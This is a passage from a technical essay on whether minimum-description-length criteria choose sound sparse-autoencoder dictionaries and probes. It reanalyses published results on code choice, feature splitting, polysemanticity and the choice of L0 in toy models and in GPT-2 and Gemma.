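Researchers can also avoid choosing a single width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE that contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. For a set of sizes $M$, training minimises the sum of their errors,

$$\sum_{m\in M} \big\|h - D_{1:m}\,z_{1:m} - c\big\|^2,$$

where $D_{1:m}$ contains only the first $m$ features. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" comes later, switching off the first feature for the word "short" would increase the smallest dictionary's error. This reduces the incentive for absorption, at some cost in the accuracy of the full dictionary.

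A hierarchical dictionary also records which features belong under which. In the toy model of absorption, the tree code described earlier for animals and birds takes 0.99 bits for the intended pair, slightly less than the 1.01 bits for the absorbed pair (own calculation).

*Tree SAE* (2026) presents a dictionary of this hierarchical kind and evaluates it with the first-letter tests for splitting and absorption. It also measures composition, the problem illustrated by the "blue square" features, by averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature. A high average suggests that several features contain the same information. However, features that divide a curve into short arcs also point in nearly the same direction, as Michaud and colleagues note, so a high average could have either cause.

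Instead of choosing one width, a researcher using these designs has to make other choices, such as the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and could use code length to compare the results.

### Different units in the same subspace

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replaced directions with units built from squared scores. An ordinary SAE feature depends on the score $w\cdot h$, while their simplest unit depends on $(w\cdot h)^2$ and larger units combine several squares. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and of equal length, $(w_1\cdot h)^2 + (w_2\cdot h)^2$ has the same value at every point on a circle centred at the origin in their plane, so one unit can respond to the whole circle.

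When dictionaries were trained on language model activations with different assumptions about the shape of a concept, they found the same subspace but had different entries. The subspace is therefore a better candidate for something real in the network than any one dictionary's list of entries.

Neither of the two original predictions is quite right. Code length does have minima, and they rule out some extremes, such as blocks of 32 directions for the Grassmannian design. But on GPT-2 the estimated code length hardly changes over a wide range of widths, and on DINOv3 the best block size depends on the design and the width. Once a researcher has chosen a type of unit and an acceptable error, code length gives a principled way to balance the size of the dictionary against the number of active units and the remaining error. The researcher can also use it to compare types of unit, but only the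 ones they tried, and a narrow win may reflect how each code was written more than it reflects the network.

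## Whether the verdict survives a change of coding scheme

Every code length depends on conventions, such as how the sender describes her model and how finely she rounds numbers. If a ranking of layers or dictionaries reflects the network, it should mostly stay the same when researchers replace one sensible convention with another. Voita and Titov provide direct evidence for probes because they scored the same representations with two codes. Each study of dictionaries has used its own code, so testing its rankings under another code takes some arithmetic.

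### Variational and online codes on the same labels

Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and take this as a sign that the results are reliable. The agreement is close on Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags. With all ten probes they tried, both codes are shorter for ELMo's layer 1 than for layer 2. The variational code takes 82 to 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 99 to 103 at layer 2, while the online code takes 87 to 96 and 107 to 116. The order of these two layers therefore holds across changes in the probe's width and depth, but the comparison of real and random tags at layer 0 could not establish such robustness.

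The two codes agree less consistently in the seven-task experiment, where they put four of the 42 pairs of representations in opposite orders (own calculation). Each task has six pairs, formed from four representations: the word vectors, the two trained layers, and the random network, which counts as one because its two layers have almost equal code lengths.

| Pair (kilobits) | Variational code | Online code |
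|---|---|---|
| Entities: layer 1 / layer 2 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Relations: layer 1 / layer 2 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Coreference, layer 2: trained / random | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
| Coreference: word vectors / random layer 1 | 57.4 / 54.5 | 60 / 65 |

Under the online code, layer 2 of the trained network is not worse than layer 1 on entities or relations, although Voita and Titov write that it is worse on all tasks.

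The entity reversal is effectively a tie under the online code and a preference for layer 1, by about 9% (own calculation), under the variational code. The online code's compression ratios are 19.8 and 19.9, so the two lengths are about 27.1 and 27.0 kilobits, a difference of half a percent. For relations, the gap is 5% in one direction under one code and 2% in the other direction under the other, on a dataset of only 6,851 labels.

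Voita and Titov varied the random seed only for part-of-speech tagging, so there is no direct estimate of the noise on the other tasks. The random network gives a rough estimate, since its two layers should be about equally informative. Those layers' online code lengths differ by up to about 1% (for example, 11.8 and 11.7 kilobits for relations). Given that difference, the online code gives no good reason to rank the two trained layers on entities, and only a weak one on relations. These two reversals matter little unless the claim is that one layer is better.

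The disagreement on coreference is harder to dismiss. At layer 2, the trained network's codelength is 5% longer than the random network's under the variational code but 15% shorter under the online code. The variational probe is probably the cause. An ordinary probe was right on 92.2% of examples from the trained layer and 90.4% from the random one, whereas the variational probe scored 90.3% and 90.5%, losing the trained network's advantage in accuracy. At layer 1 the variational probe kept most of that advantage, and both codes rank the trained network first. A researcher who had run only the variational code would have concluded that training made coreference harder to extract at layer 2.

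The two codes also give gaps of different sizes, even where they give the same order. The following table shows how much of layer 1's saving over plain word vectors the random network also achieves.

| Task (own calculation) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 77% | 62% |
| Phrase type | 53% | 12% |
| Grammatical dependency | 71% | 68% |
| Named entity type | 46% | 38% |
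| Semantic role | 57% | 9% |
| Coreference | 41% | none |
| Relation between nouns | 51% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain on semantic roles comes from training under the online code, but less than half does under the variational code. Voita and Titov state that, measured by compression, the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. At layer 1 this holds under the online code, but under the variational code the figure is 59% for part of speech and 54% for dependencies (own calculation). The two codes therefore support the claim that training helps, but not any particular figure for how much.

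### A larger disagreement on images

Voita and Titov found the agreement between their codes surprising, because an earlier comparison had found the variational code to be much longer than the online code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of two image datasets to someone who already has the images. For MNIST, a uniform code took 199 kilobits, the best variational code took 22.2 (they report 24.1 elsewhere), and the best online code took 4.10. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 166, 89.0 and 45.3.

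The choice of code also changed which network ranked best. Small convolutional networks gave the shortest variational codes, while much deeper networks gave the shortest online codes. On CIFAR-10, the network with the shortest variational code classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for the network with the shortest online code.

In classical statistics, the choice of code matters less. The lengths of two-part, Bayesian and online codes differ by only a bounded amount if the data come from the model and several other conditions hold. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

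Another weakness of the variational code is that it is longer than the exact Bayesian code by the KL divergence between $\beta$, the sender's distribution over weights, and the exact posterior. Blier and Ollivier did not determine why their variational code was longer than the online one. They used independent normal distributions for the weights, which may approximate the posterior poorly. Training may also have failed to find the best $\beta$, or the exact Bayesian code may also be longer than the online one. Trying several priors gave similar results. Voita and Titov suspect the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used, because their own gave code lengths close to the online ones on most tasks.

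The two codes also measure a model's description length differently. For the online code, it is the amount by which the total codelength exceeds the codelength of the labels under the fully trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this interpretation had lacked a rigorous basis, and proves that the code's regret (roughly, this excess) is an upper bound on a description length for the parameters. That length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the learning algorithm produces on the given inputs, whereas the variational code uses a prior that the sender and receiver fix in advance. Weights that training reaches easily can therefore take few bits to describe under the online code and many under the variational code.

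### What the training procedure adds

The online code requires no choice of prior, but its length depends on how well the network learns at every stage. Blier and Ollivier describe one consequence, the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, their best network predicted labels better than a uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Keeping the network, data and type of code the same, they then let the sender choose the number of training passes separately for each block, which shortened the code from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits. Announcing these choices takes about 45 bits (own calculation).

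In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) compared two training methods, running 250 random configurations of each on most datasets. The usual method, which Voita and Titov also used, trains a new network from scratch for each block. The other continuously updates a single network while replaying old examples. Continuous training gave the shortest code at nearly every level of computing, but on CIFAR-100, an image classification dataset with 100 classes, training from scratch gave a shorter code when a lot of computing was available. Which method gives the shortest code therefore depends partly on how much computing is available.

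The differences are large. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, encoding the ImageNet labels took 3.32 million nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in earlier work and 2.21 million with the new method. On CIFAR-10, three techniques together reduced the code from 32.4 to 23.3 thousand nats. Most of the reduction came from standardising the weights of the convolutional layers, which arguably changes the network as well as its training. Another technique, forward calibration, only adjusts how confident the predictions are, using each batch of labels after encoding it. On its own, it shortened the code by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

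A 2% gap between two layers, like the one for relations under the online code, is no larger than that. It could reflect how well the training procedure suits each layer rather than how the layers represent relations. If researchers tune the procedure for one representation and reuse it for others, they bias the comparison by an unknown amount.

Some rankings do survive changes in training. Bornschein and colleagues built 100,000 images by placing three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels, with the red digit as the label. Networks that saw one, two or all three channels did about equally well on held-out images. The online code was about 300 nats shorter for the network that saw only red, mainly because the others were slower to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits during the first 2,000 examples. The result held for other architectures and training settings. A difference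 in how quickly networks learn can therefore be much more robust than the absolute length of an online code, which is very sensitive to the training procedure.

### The choices in coding a dictionary

Codes for dictionaries involve more choices, and these differ even within a single paper. In the table, the first two columns of choices come from *Interpretability as Compression* and the last from *Structuring Sparsity*.

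| Choice | GPT-2 calculation | MNIST experiment | Block dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to identify active features | the same for every index | entropy of each feature | bits to pick one set of blocks |
| Precision of coefficients | 7 bits | about 5 bits | depends on the allowed error |
| Allowed error | 7% for the SAE, none for the others | the same squared error for all | 10% or 20% of the variance |
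| Remaining error included | no | no | yes |
| Dictionary included | no | no | yes |

When two SAEs have similar description lengths, the choice of index code can decide which is shorter. The GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. A hypothetical SAE with 50,000 features, an L0 of 62 and the same error has a shorter code if each SAE uses fixed-length indices, at 1,402 bits to 1,405. With an entropy code and equally common features, the GPT-2 SAE has the shorter code, at 1,107 bits to 1,122 (own calculation). A plain list of indices uses bits to record the order of the active features, which isn't needed, and a longer list wastes more. The entropy code avoids this waste, which helps the SAE with the higher L0.

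Precision mainly affects comparisons with the raw activations. At 7 bits per number, the raw activations take 3.8 times as many bits as the SAE. This ratio rises from 3.0 at 5 bits to 6.2 at 16 bits because the raw code consists entirely of coefficients, while the SAE code also includes indices (own calculation). Storing numbers at unnecessarily high precision therefore overstates how much the SAE compresses.

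The measure of error affects which features are worth sending. Suppose activations have a variance of 16 along a direction that later layers ignore, and a variance of 1 along a direction they use. A dictionary with only the first direction leaves a squared error of 1, and one with only the second leaves 16. Squared error therefore favours the first dictionary, but only the second preserves the output. *Structuring Sparsity* sets its tolerance using downstream tasks and reports similar results at 10% and 20%.

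Leaving out the remaining error is safe only if all the candidates have the same error. For Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 SAEs, counting only the bits for features would have selected the narrowest width, 768, instead of 49,152.

### Storing the data in the dictionary

The last row of the table matters most in the extreme case where a dictionary memorises its data. Suppose a researcher has activations for 300 million GPT-2 tokens and stores every one as a dictionary entry. To transmit an activation, she sends the index of its entry, which takes $\log_2(3\times10^8) \approx 28$ bits, and a 7-bit coefficient. The total is about 35 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE.

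*Interpretability as Compression* leaves the dictionary out of the description length. That is reasonable for an SAE with a fixed width, but the stored dictionary grows by one entry per token, and each entry has 768 numbers of 7 bits each.

| Bits per token (own calculation) | Index and coefficients | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 0.45 | 1,405 |
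| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |

Including the dictionary in the description length therefore moves the stored activations from first place to last. They become slightly worse than raw activations, because the sender transmits every activation in full plus an index to it.

The SAE's remaining fourfold advantage again comes largely from the error it is allowed. If the stored entries may also lose 7% of the variance, some code can describe each of them in at most about 1,473 bits, which brings the total for the stored dictionary to roughly 1,500 bits (own calculation). Including the dictionary in the description length removes the memoriser's huge advantage, but does not show that the SAE is much better than the memoriser at equal error.

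Held-out data also rule out the stored dictionary. A token's activation depends on the text before it, so most new activations will not closely match any stored entry, and the error on new text will be too high. *Interpretability as Compression* recommends using held-out error for small datasets and uses it in its MNIST experiment. This safeguard works even if the sender leaves out the dictionary, but it is a pass-or-fail test and does not balance a moderate increase in width against a moderate fall in error.

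For SAEs of practical width, encoding the dictionary makes little difference when the dataset is large. Over 300 million tokens, a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features adds 0.9 bits per token and one with 98,304 adds 1.8, while the earlier estimates of their total code lengths differed by 44 bits. Over a million tokens, they would add 264 and 528 bits per token, and the choice of width would depend heavily on how the sender codes the dictionaries (own calculation).

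### Splitting under a joint code

Another convention in *Interpretability as Compression* is to code each feature separately, as if it were independent of the others. A sender who wanted the shortest message would use the correlations between features.

In the paper's splitting model, features $A$ and $B$ are each on for 10% of inputs. A dictionary can represent them with two features or with three that never occur together. Either way, the receiver learns which of four cases holds: neither, only $A$, only $B$, or both. A joint code gives each case a length that depends on its probability. If both are on with probability $q$, the average length is

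$$-(0.8+q)\log_2(0.8+q) \;-\; 2(0.1-q)\log_2(0.1-q) \;-\; q\log_2 q.$$

Nothing in this expression depends on how many features the dictionary has.

| Probability that both are on | Two features, separately | Three features, separately | Either dictionary, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 (own calculation) | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

With a joint code, splitting neither helps nor hurts. The preference in the paper comes entirely from coding the features separately.

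The same is true of the other small examples. With a joint code, cats and dogs take 1.58 bits under either dictionary, and the three colours and three shapes take 3.17 bits whether the dictionary has six features or nine. For animals and birds, the joint code takes 0.884 bits, the same as the tree (own calculation). So the tree's shorter code is not evidence that "animal" is a better unit than "animal, except birds".

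Coding the features separately adds their total correlation to the joint code length. Total correlation is the sum of the features' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero when the features are independent. In the second row of the table, it is 0.090 bits for two features and 0.012 for three (own calculation). Among dictionaries that distinguish the same cases, choosing the shortest separate code therefore means choosing the features that are closest to statistically independent. That may be a sensible statistical preference, but it does not follow from brevity.

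The paper would reply that people have to read features one at a time, so the total code length must be the sum of the features' code lengths.

The reply gives a good reason to want additive decoders, but the last step doesn't follow if code length means the length of a message. A receiver can decompress a jointly coded message, obtain the same list of active features and read them one at a time. The correlations help shorten the message but need not appear in the explanation. Separate coding makes sense if the bits instead stand for the reader's effort and readers cannot use correlations to reduce it. That is doubtful, since someone who has just read "animal" will find "bird" less surprising.

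The paper already relaxes the rule for trees, because a person can understand a tree as a whole, and suggests in a footnote doing the same for groups of features that are active together. *Structuring Sparsity* similarly uses one index for a whole block. Each exception changes which dependences the code can use, and therefore which dictionary has the shortest code, so the ranking depends on a judgement about what people can understand as a whole.

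### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The invariance theorem guarantees that, for any data, the shortest programs in two universal languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, so the choice between those languages might matter less as the data grows.

However, none of the codes in these comparisons is a universal language. A variational code for two-layer probes can express only two-layer probes, and a code that treats features separately cannot express correlations between them. The difference in length between two such restricted codes can keep growing as data is added. In the XOR example, the linear probe needs a full bit for every label, while the two-layer probe needs almost none once the sender has transmitted its weights. In the splitting model with $q = 0.05$, coding two features separately takes 0.090 extra bits per input, or about 27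 million bits over 300 million inputs (own calculation).

Even if the theorem did apply, its constant could be larger than the differences researchers want to interpret. An interpreter of 10,000 bytes takes 80,000 bits. ELMo's first two layers differ by 18,000 bits on part-of-speech tags under the variational code, and by 400 bits on relations. On coreference, trained and random networks differ by about 10,000 bits under the online code. The constant would matter much less for the activations of 300 million tokens, which take about $4\times10^{11}$ bits with the GPT-2 SAE (own calculation). For dictionaries, the more serious problem is that the codes are not universal.

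Switching to universal languages would also defeat the purpose of probing. A fixed program that contains ELMo's weights can compute layer 1 from the word vectors of a sentence. The shortest program for the labels given those word vectors is thus longer than the shortest one given layer 1 by at most the length of that fixed program, however many labels there are. As with mutual information, the difference between the layers would become negligible on a large enough dataset. Comparing how easy a property is to extract requires a restricted reader, so the result depends on the restriction.

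No general procedure can find the shortest program for a dataset. Every code length measured in practice is an upper bound on the shortest possible length, and comparing two upper bounds does not establish which of the two shortest lengths is smaller. The coreference reversal is an example, since the variational method probably missed a better code for the trained layer.

A comparison is much safer when one of the two lengths has a lower bound. Blier and Ollivier prove one for random labels. If each of $n$ labels is chosen independently and uniformly from $K$ classes, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$, no program on a given machine can send them in fewer than $n\log_2 K - \delta - 1$ bits, even with access to the inputs. For $\delta = 20$, the probability that any program saves more than 21 bits is at most about one in a million.

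The same counting argument can support Voita and Titov's main result. In the control task, the experimenter draws one random tag for each distinct word. Assume for illustration that the corpus has 40,000 distinct words and that each draw carries 4 bits of randomness. Then any code chosen before the draw needs at least 160,000 bits on average to send the control tags, whatever the activations contain. The real tags take 85,000 bits at layer 1 with a code that Voita and Titov computed (own calculation). On these assumptions, their code for the real tags is shorter than the expected length of any such code for the random ones. No comparable lower bound separates layer 1 from layer 2, or one SAE from another.

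## Whether the shortest code finds features known to be present

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often test a criterion on features they planted themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each is active, add up the active directions to make artificial activations, and train dictionaries on those activations. They can then compare each learned feature with the planted ones, as Fel and colleagues did for block dictionaries.

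A criterion that selects the wrong dictionary in a simple test with planted features is hard to trust in a complicated case. Success is weaker evidence, because planted features usually add up linearly, while real activations may contain curves or hierarchies, or may not divide into units at all. The experimenter also decides what counts as one feature. If she plants $A$ and $B$ separately, a dictionary with features for "both", "only $A$" and "only $B$" counts as wrong, even if it reconstructs every activation exactly.

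### Entropy and the number of factors

The most encouraging result, and one of the earliest, comes from a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, in which Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson and colleagues suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They write the activations as $A = SD$, where $S$ holds the sparse coefficients and $D$ is the dictionary. To measure the information in each matrix, they sort its entries into a histogram with 100 bins, treat the histogram as a probability distribution, and add up $-\log_2 p$ over all entries. The total for both matrices is close to a two-part code length and, unlike the measure in *Interpretability as Compression*, includes the dictionary.

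As with SAEs, a dictionary that is too large needs more bits to identify its active features, while one that is too small must activate more features or leave more error.

To test the measure, the team made sparse vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries and projected them randomly into 32 dimensions. They then ran a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted squared error against total information. The curves "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best combinations of error and information, and matched the true factors' directions most closely.

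The team presented this experiment as preliminary and wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". Anthropic's researchers later tried a measure of this kind on SAEs for a one-layer transformer. Total information did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed, and it was lower in some runs with hundreds of active features than in sparser runs. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports interpretable features but no clear evidence that they are the "true features".

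Entropy can also count features without a search over dictionary sizes. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation strength and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

$F$ measures how many features a network packs into its neurons. Four equally used features give $F = 4$, and unequal use gives a smaller number. In toy models, $F$ had a correlation of 0.94 with the known value.

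A dictionary can have the right number of features but the wrong features. A forum post, *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, considers inputs that combine one of two $x$ features with one of two $y$ features. A dictionary can contain the four planted features or the four combinations, such as $x_1 + y_1$. The combinations reduce the total activation strength from 2 to $\sqrt2$ for the same weight sizes, so the usual SAE training penalty favours them. If all four combinations are equally common, $F$ is 4 for both dictionaries. As with the colours and shapes, the combinations also have the shorter code when each feature is coded separately, at 3.25 bits per input compared with 4 for the planted features (own calculation). The two dictionaries are the same size, so including the dictionary in the code length does not change which code is shorter.

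### A score for mixed features

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that error and sparsity cannot be enough to find planted features, because the SAEs that do best on both often mix concepts. They add a third quantity, which measures how far each learned feature is from its closest planted concept. For learned directions $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_m$ and planted directions $v_\ell$, the polysemanticity score is

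$$P = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A feature contributes 0 to the sum if it points along one concept, and 1/2 if it mixes two perpendicular concepts equally, since its squared cosine with each is then 1/2. The score does not penalise duplicates or missing concepts, so a dictionary made up only of copies of one planted direction scores a perfect 0.

It can also miss absorption if researchers apply it only to the decoder. In the cat-and-dog layer, the direction $a$ scores 0 even when its feature is off for dogs. Mencattini and colleagues also define a version that includes the encoder's score. An encoder vector $a - d$, which keeps the animal feature off for dogs, adds 1/2 to that score (own calculation).

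Let $R$ be an SAE's L0 and $D$ its average squared error. The main object of the paper is the lowest L0 that any SAE in a given class can reach within limits on error and polysemanticity:

$$R^*(D_0,P_0) = \inf\{R : D \le D_0,\ P \le P_0\}.$$

By the monotonicity theorem, lowering $P_0$, the limit on polysemanticity, can never lower the minimum $R^*$. Every SAE that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit can only remove SAEs from consideration, which cannot lower the minimum. For the same reason, tightening the limit at a fixed L0 cannot reduce the lowest possible error.

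The theorem is general because its proof does not use the meaning of $P$ or $R$. It holds if $R$ is a code length in bits, so requiring pure features can never shorten the best code. It also holds if $P$ is replaced by an irrelevant score, such as the share of features whose first weight is positive. The theorem allows the penalty for purity to be zero. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge this, although they write in their summary that monosemantic features "necessarily" come with an increase in rate and distortion.

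### How large the penalty is

To calculate the size of the penalty, they need stronger assumptions. The planted concepts are perpendicular, have length 1 and are either on or off. The SAE has no biases, and its features and reconstructions are sums of whole concepts. For a monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept,

$$D + R = \text{expected number of active concepts}.$$

Representing an active concept adds 1 to L0, while omitting it adds 1 to the squared error. A mixed feature can do better because it reconstructs two concepts while adding only 1 to L0.

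Mencattini and colleagues use this identity to calculate a "rate tax". Suppose the best SAE at some L0 is polysemantic and no monosemantic SAE with that L0 or less can match its error. This assumption alone implies that any monosemantic SAE that does match the error must have a higher L0. They use the identity to calculate how much higher it must be.

They then tested the tradeoff with 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, with about 0.6 concepts active per sample. They trained TopK SAEs with one to eight active features, seven random seeds and a range of penalties on polysemanticity. Stricter limits on polysemanticity led to worse combinations of L0 and error. At most six of the 20 concept directions can be perpendicular to each other in six dimensions, so the experiment shows that the tradeoff can occur outside the identity's assumptions. However, some of the worsening may come from overlap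 between the planted directions rather than from concepts occurring together.

### Merging two concepts

These results concern L0, while the case for MDL is that minimizing code length avoids some of the mistakes that minimizing L0 encourages. To see how far this holds, suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are perpendicular concepts of length 1, each active on 10% of inputs, and $C$ is independent of the others. The table compares four dictionaries when $A$ and $B$ occur together on 8% of inputs and when they do so on 1%, the rate expected by chance. In the second and fourth dictionaries, the merged feature is active only when both concepts are. As in *Interpretability as Compression*, each feature has its own code.

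| Dictionary (own calculation) | L0 (8%) | Error (8%) | Bits (8%) | L0 (1%) | Error (1%) | Bits (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$, $C$ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.938 |
| $A+B$, $C$ | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.871 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.550 |
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | 0.30 | 0 | 1.407 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.407 |
| $A+B$, only $A$, only $B$, $C$ | 0.22 | 0 | 1.154 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.423 |

When $A$ and $B$ usually occur together, the merged dictionary has a lower L0, a lower error and a shorter code than the other two-feature dictionary. A researcher who allows an error of 0.10 would therefore select it by code length. If she allows no error, she would select the four-feature dictionary, which also contains the merged feature and takes 0.25 fewer bits than the planted features.

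As in the earlier splitting model, code length favors keeping $A$ and $B$ separate when they occur together only by chance. If no error is allowed, the planted features have the shorter code, although their L0 is slightly higher. The two-feature merged dictionary has a very short code, but its error of 0.18 would rule it out at a tolerance of 0.10.

The example also shows that the penalty depends on how often $A$ and $B$ occur together. L0 and error add up to 0.30 for the monosemantic dictionaries, as the identity requires, and to 0.22 or 0.29 for the merged ones. The saving equals the probability that both features occur together, so it is zero if they never do.

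Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed features result from joint occurrence, not correlation. In the two-feature case, merging lowers the error only if $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than $B$ occurs without $A$. If they occur together on 4% of inputs and $B$ occurs without $A$ on 6%, merging raises the error even though their correlation is 0.33. At zero error, however, features for "both", "only $A$" and "only $B$" have a shorter code than the planted pair, at 0.897 bits compared with 0.938 (own calculation). Choosing the shortest code can therefore favour a mixed feature where a limit on dictionary size would not.

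### Testing interpretability measures on Gemma

Researchers cannot compute the polysemanticity score for a real network because it requires the planted directions, so they use substitutes such as automatic interpretability scores. Mencattini and colleagues propose testing these substitutes by checking whether they show the predicted tradeoff.

Their test uses pairs of SAEs in which one is lower than the other on L0, error, or both, and higher on neither. A measure fails on a pair if it rates that SAE as less polysemantic. They announce tests on Gemma and GPT-2 SAEs but report results only for Gemma, using nine measures from a public benchmark. Automatic interpretability failed on 89% of pairs of TopK SAEs and 99% of pairs of ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, failed on 35% of TopK pairs and 71% of ReLU pairs. A measure of feature splitting, at 44% and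 41%, was the only one to fail on fewer than half the pairs of both types.

However, the monotonicity theorem doesn't justify this test, because it concerns the best SAE within given limits on L0 and error, not every pair of trained SAEs. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 50 and an error of 0.10, and another has an L0 of 60 and an error of 0.12. The theorem allows the first to be less polysemantic as well, in which case the second is worse on all three measures. The first SAE also meets the second's looser limits, so the lowest polysemanticity available within those limits cannot be higher than the first's. Any measure would pass a test that compared only the lowest values within each set of limits, even a random number assigned to each SAE. The earlier finding that automatic scores were similar for trained and random transformers is a better reason to distrust those scores.

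### The wrong number of active features

In the table, mixing depends on which dictionaries the researcher compares. In practice, it also depends on the L0 she sets. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that setting L0 too low makes an SAE mix features even when its dictionary is large enough for all of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The other four learned features each gained a component of $f_0$. When they made the correlations negative, the four gained a negative component of $f_0$. A language-model SAE might similarly learn a "French poetry" feature with a negative component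 of "Harry Potter", because the two topics rarely occur together.

A larger experiment had 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 learned only mixed features, while one trained with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the planted features. Anyone comparing reconstruction at that sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

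They prove that this incentive is general for a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights and which has no biases. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit on L0 allows only $i$ to be active. Tilt learned feature $i$ slightly towards $j$, so that it points along $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$. The error within the plane of the two features becomes

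$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

which falls at a rate of $2m_im_j$ as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero. On inputs where $j$ is absent or its own feature is also active, the tilt adds an error proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. With both strengths equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tilt reduces the error from 1 to 0.80 when $j$ is left out and adds at most 0.02 otherwise (own calculation). The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

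The theorem predicts a positive tilt for any pair in this situation, whatever its correlation. In the five-feature experiments, however, negative correlation caused a negative tilt and zero correlation caused none. This is probably because a trained SAE has a bias, which can supply the average amount of $f_0$ and leave only the correlated part to be mixed in. Mencattini and colleagues also assume zero biases, so their claim that joint occurrence matters, rather than correlation, may not hold for ordinary SAEs.

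The L0 at the start of training also matters. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, but one that began at 2 still had many wrong features after reaching 11. A search that starts at a very low L0 can therefore get stuck. The result of the code-length search for image dictionaries similarly depended on whether it grew or pruned them.

### Can code length choose L0?

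Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that MDL cannot choose an L0 for a given dictionary width, because the method requires candidates to have nearly the same error. This is a fair objection to the procedure in *Interpretability as Compression*, since changing L0 at a fixed width usually changes the error. The objection does not apply to codes that include the remaining error, such as the one for block dictionaries.

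In their 50-feature experiment, at 7 bits per coefficient, each active feature takes 12.6 bits, so the mixed SAE with an L0 of 5 takes 63 bits and the planted dictionary with an L0 of 11 takes 139. The planted dictionary reconstructs its activations almost exactly, while the mixed SAE leaves an error of 2.73 across at most 50 dimensions. Reducing that error to $\delta$ takes at most $25\log_2(2.73/\delta)$ bits by Shannon's formula. By this rough estimate, the planted dictionary has the shorter code only if the allowed error is below about 0.33 (own calculation). A better code for the mixed SAE's error would lower this threshold. Code length can therefore be used to choose between values of L0, but a loose error tolerance can lead to the same mixed features as a low L0.

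Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different guide, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. If many learned features contain part of the same planted feature, their decoder vectors become more similar. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best at around the same value. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that many are too sparse. On one Gemma layer, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, and they recommend using it more to rule out a low L0 than to find the exact optimum.

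Nobody knows the true L0 of either model, so the agreement with probing is only indirect support. In an earlier study by Chanin and other colleagues, first-letter features in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100. The best L0 may depend on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others, after finding signs of both in an SAE with an L0 of 750.

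### When the best dictionary is the planted one

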